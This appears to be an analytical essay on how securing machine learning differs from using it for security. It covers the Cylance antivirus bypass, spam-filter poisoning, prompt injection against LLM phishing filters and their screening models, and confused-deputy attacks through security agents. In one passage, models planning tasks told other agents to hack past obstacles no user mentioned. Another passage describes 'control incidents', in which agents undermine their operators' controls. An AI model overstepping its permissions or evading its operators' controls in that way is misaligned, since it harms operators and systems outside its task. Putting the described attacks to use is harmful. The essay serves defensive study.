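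This is a strong case for using AI for security, and McGraw didn't contest it. Defenders can accept what he has said about neglect and still use the tools. The two men's priorities compete only when a security team has to choose between them. Evron's account suggests this will happen often, because he describes security chiefs as having no time for anything beyond their top few priorities. A team that spends this year learning to find flaws with AI may not get round to examining the AI systems its colleagues have installed.

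Evron also gave an example of what such a team might miss. He said that OpenClaw, an AI agent he described as "completely insecure", had 1.5 million users within a day or two of its release. He added that security usually slows a business down, but this time people were adopting the technology without waiting.

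## Cases where the two problems meet

Some of the AI systems a company has to protect are its own security tools. In 2020 McGraw and colleagues called securing ML and using ML for security "two distinct practices", but a single product can need both.

### An antivirus program under attack

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney firm, announced that they could get malicious files past CylancePROTECT, as TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was harmful. According to an extract from their post in the AI Incident Database, the technique worked on all of the top 10 malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

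The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed the problem and promised a fix within days. On 21 July it said the technique was not a "universal bypass", because it defeated only one anti-malware component, and only in certain circumstances. In its own tests the technique worked half the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises software vulnerabilities.

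Cylance added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, then called the vulnerability "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center was less sure, because it regarded the flaw as one instance of a common weakness in ML and thought the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough room to try again. It based this view partly on models that recognise faces and road scenes, and knew of no public evidence on whether files are harder to disguise.

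How much malware the product catches is a question about ML for security, and whether an attacker can make it miss malware is a question about the security of ML. As with the phishing filter, a high catch rate doesn't rule out a successful attack, but successful attacks lower the catch rate. Suppose a product catches 99% of ordinary malware, and a disguise works on half the files it would otherwise have caught. If nobody uses the disguise, the product still catches 99%. If a fifth of all malware uses it, the catch rate drops to 89%, and if all malware does, to just under 50%. A buyer can't determine the right figure from a test, because it depends on how many attackers choose to use the disguise.

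Attackers are also automating the search for ways to disguise malicious code. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a June 2026 case in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents took ideas from published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. GAO doesn't say whether the products used ML, so the case can't be counted as another attack on an ML product like Cylance's, but it suggests that vendors should expect attackers to run their own tests against security products.

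### The paper that blurred the line

The Barreno paper behind BIML's complaint about blurring is *Can machine learning be secure?*, from 2006. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended its classification of attacks, which has three parts:

- Influence: a causative attack tampers with the training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits mistakes that the system already makes.
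- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful through. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by getting it to block harmless things.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular item, such as a single email. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

Two options on each of three scales make eight classes. Barreno and his co-authors illustrate them with a spam filter:

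| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: honest mail suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The spammer sends harmless messages made of the same words as a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them. | The attacker mixes ordinary words into spam, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail. |
| Exploratory | The spammer disguises the spam. | The attacker floods the victim's inbox. |

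In one example, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words a message contains can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the earlier message is harmless, it may let the spam through as well.

The attacker doesn't need much influence over the training. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They also showed how an attacker could stop a victim from receiving one specific email.

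These attacks work because many learning methods, like the buyer's test, assume that future mail will resemble the training mail, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. A spammer can violate it by changing either the mail the filter learns from or the mail it has to classify. Barreno and colleagues therefore model the situation as a game in which the defender chooses a training procedure, the attacker chooses or alters data, and the filter's error rate depends on what both do.

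When the ML system is a detector, there is a strong reason to study the two problems together. How well a spam filter works depends partly on how spammers respond to it. Both problems also affect design choices such as how often to retrain. A filter that never retrains falls behind as spam changes, but retraining every night gives spammers a nightly chance to poison the training data, so an engineer has to consider both detection and poisoning when setting the schedule. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, includes both problems in its definition of the field as the study of "effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent".

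BIML's "confusingly" is therefore too harsh for work on detectors, but it works better as a warning about the rest of ML. The bank's loan model isn't used for security, and the husky classifier failed without an attacker, so researchers who took the spam filter as their standard example could easily overlook both. BIML's 2020 report does acknowledge this line of research. It cites the 2010 article on untrustworthy data, and its advice to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, "and to what extent", closely matches the article's wording.

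### A model that screens another model's inputs

Suppose the company with the LLM phishing filter puts a second LLM in front of it to check emails for hidden instructions. This is a use of ML for security, and because it protects an ML system, it is also a way of securing ML. Attackers can target the second LLM too.

The ML-for-security question is how many trick messages the screen stops, and the security-of-ML question is whether an attacker can write one that gets past the screen and also controls the filter. Suppose the screen misses 5% of trick messages, and the filter follows 10% of those it reads. If the two models' failures are unrelated, 0.5% of trick messages succeed. But if every message that gets past the screen also controls the filter, 5% succeed. Testing each model separately can't distinguish these cases, and two models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses.

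Phil Venables said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026 that he thought agents could usefully check other agents' output, including code, "as long as there's sufficient independence".

Having a model screen its own answers is quick, but the check is hardly independent. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Tim Schulz told McGraw about showing a model its own answer and asking whether it would have given that answer if nobody were attacking it. Schulz found the idea fascinating and said such checks add relatively little delay. McGraw joked that the model would apologise and say it only wanted to please. Neither man cited test results, but the worry behind McGraw's joke is reasonable, because an attack that influenced the answer might also influence the check.

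McGraw also asked whether to put such "watchers" inside the model or outside it, as a firewall or wrapper. Schulz said that most companies rent models whose weights they don't hold, which limits their options for now.

US government guidance now recommends protecting the systems that monitor AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (NIST now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI".) The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to "validate and secure monitors".

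### A model that attacks another model

A company might also use one model to red team another, for example by having it write thousands of trick emails to test the phishing filter. This raises a question about ML for security, which is how many real weaknesses the attacking model can find, and one about security of ML, which is how secure the filter is. A successful attack partly answers both, since it shows that the attacking model works and that the filter has a weakness. If the attacks keep failing, the filter may be strong or the attacking model may be weak, so the test is again a badness-ometer, with the attacking model's ability as an extra unknown.

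The extra unknown matters if models are better at attacking ordinary software than at attacking AI, as Mindgard's *Mythos Isn't an AI Security Strategy* argues they are. Models such as Claude Mythos learned from decades of published software vulnerabilities, but Mindgard estimates that the published material on attacking AI systems is several orders of magnitude smaller. Mindgard adds that an AI system's behaviour changes with its prompt, tools and data, so a test shows only how the system behaved at the time.

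Mindgard sells AI security testing and offers no test results to support the claim about Mythos. The shortage of published examples may also matter less than Mindgard suggests, because a model can try an attack, check whether it worked and try again. But the advice to repeat the test after every change is sound whichever model attacks.

McGraw's complaint that industry is "over focused" on AI for security fits this case badly, because a company is using AI for security to work on the security of AI.

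The attacking model also needs monitoring. Schulz described models that plan a task and hand parts of it to other agents. Some of these models had told the agents to hack past an obstacle, although no user had asked for it. A red-team model that did this could attack systems outside the test.

### A security agent with access

An AI agent can respond to an attack as well as detect it. In the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write that some security teams are experimenting with groups of AI agents that identify attacks, respond to them and check on one another. They also list automatic lockdown among the possible uses of AI in defence.

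Whether such an agent stops attacks faster than the staff could is a question about ML for security. Its speed doesn't show whether someone can steer it or whether it might misuse its access unprompted, which are questions about security of ML. Speed can make either failure more harmful, because a company will probably give a successful agent more access.

McGraw described an LLM with tools as "an active insider with possibly too much privilege", and Schulz agreed. Security engineers have long known a version of this problem as the confused deputy, in which someone without access tricks a program that has it. Suppose the phishing filter can now disable accounts. A fraudster who is about to request a false payment could send an email that causes the filter to lock out the one accountant likely to notice. In Barreno's terms, this is a targeted availability attack, carried out through the security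 tool itself.

McGraw raised a similar danger with Venables when he asked how to prevent "an autoimmune reaction inside of our own systems". Venables liked the comparison with an immune system, but talked about detecting an attack in one place and quickly spreading the defence to others. Spreading it quickly would be a disadvantage if the agent had mistaken the accountant for an intruder.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without being told to by either the operator or an adversary. This supports McGraw's objection to the word "adversarial". On 9 November, NIST (2026) released for comment a new draft of the catalogue of attacks on ML. The draft concentrates on agents, but its subject is still attacks.

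The obvious precautions don't depend on how good the agent is. The company can withhold permissions that the agent doesn't need and require a person to approve anything hard to undo. Venables expects people to keep reviewing the most critical code, such as the code that signs a bank's largest payments, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's most drastic actions.

### What the pair leaves out

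Defending against attackers who use AI is a third problem, and the defence may not involve ML. A company that owns no AI can still receive a phishing email that an LLM wrote. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into devices with stolen credentials, because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Turning on multi-factor authentication would have helped more than a better malware detector or a better-protected model.

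NIST's draft profile gives this problem its own heading. Megas and colleagues divide the field into "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (using AI in defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attacks that use AI). "Secure" and "Defend" correspond closely to McGraw's pair. The draft shows the three areas as overlapping circles and explains that each helps the other two. For example, a company's AI defences work better when it has secured its AI systems. NIST also asked reviewers whether to present the areas side by side or separately, which is a practical version of BIML's worry about blurring the two problems.

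The profile isn't final. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent AI terminology. The project's web page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. The page describes the subject as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity" and lists three sources of risk.

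The draft profile's three headings cover only cybersecurity, so they don't help a security chief with the questions about safety, bias and privacy that Venables heard company boards ask. He said boards increasingly expect the security chief to answer for all of these areas, and that some chiefs welcome this while others push back.

Securing machine learning, McGraw's side of the distinction, already covers some of these questions. BIML's list includes leaks of private data and racial bias that a badly designed dataset can train into facial recognition. But a loan model could resist every attack and still treat applicants unfairly, so a board would be right to ask about bias separately.

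### Buying an AI security product

A single product can raise questions both about using machine learning for security and about securing machine learning. A team that treats its new phishing filter only as "AI for security" will probably test it on fresh mail and count the errors, without checking whether the filter itself is secure against attack.

The company should also pay someone to attack the filter. The testers should get repeated tries, as a fraudster would, and report how many attempts they needed and what share of messages got through. The team can ask the vendor whether the company's mail will become training data, who trained the underlying model, and what the vendor changed after the last successful attack. The team can draw further questions from BIML's nine components.

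The filter also shouldn't be the only defence, since a message that fools the model may still break a fixed rule. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised companies to add other layers of detection, for instance at the mail server, and told developers to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside ML.

If the vendor can't say how the filter behaves under attack, the team can still use it to label suspicious mail but shouldn't yet let it delete messages or disable accounts.
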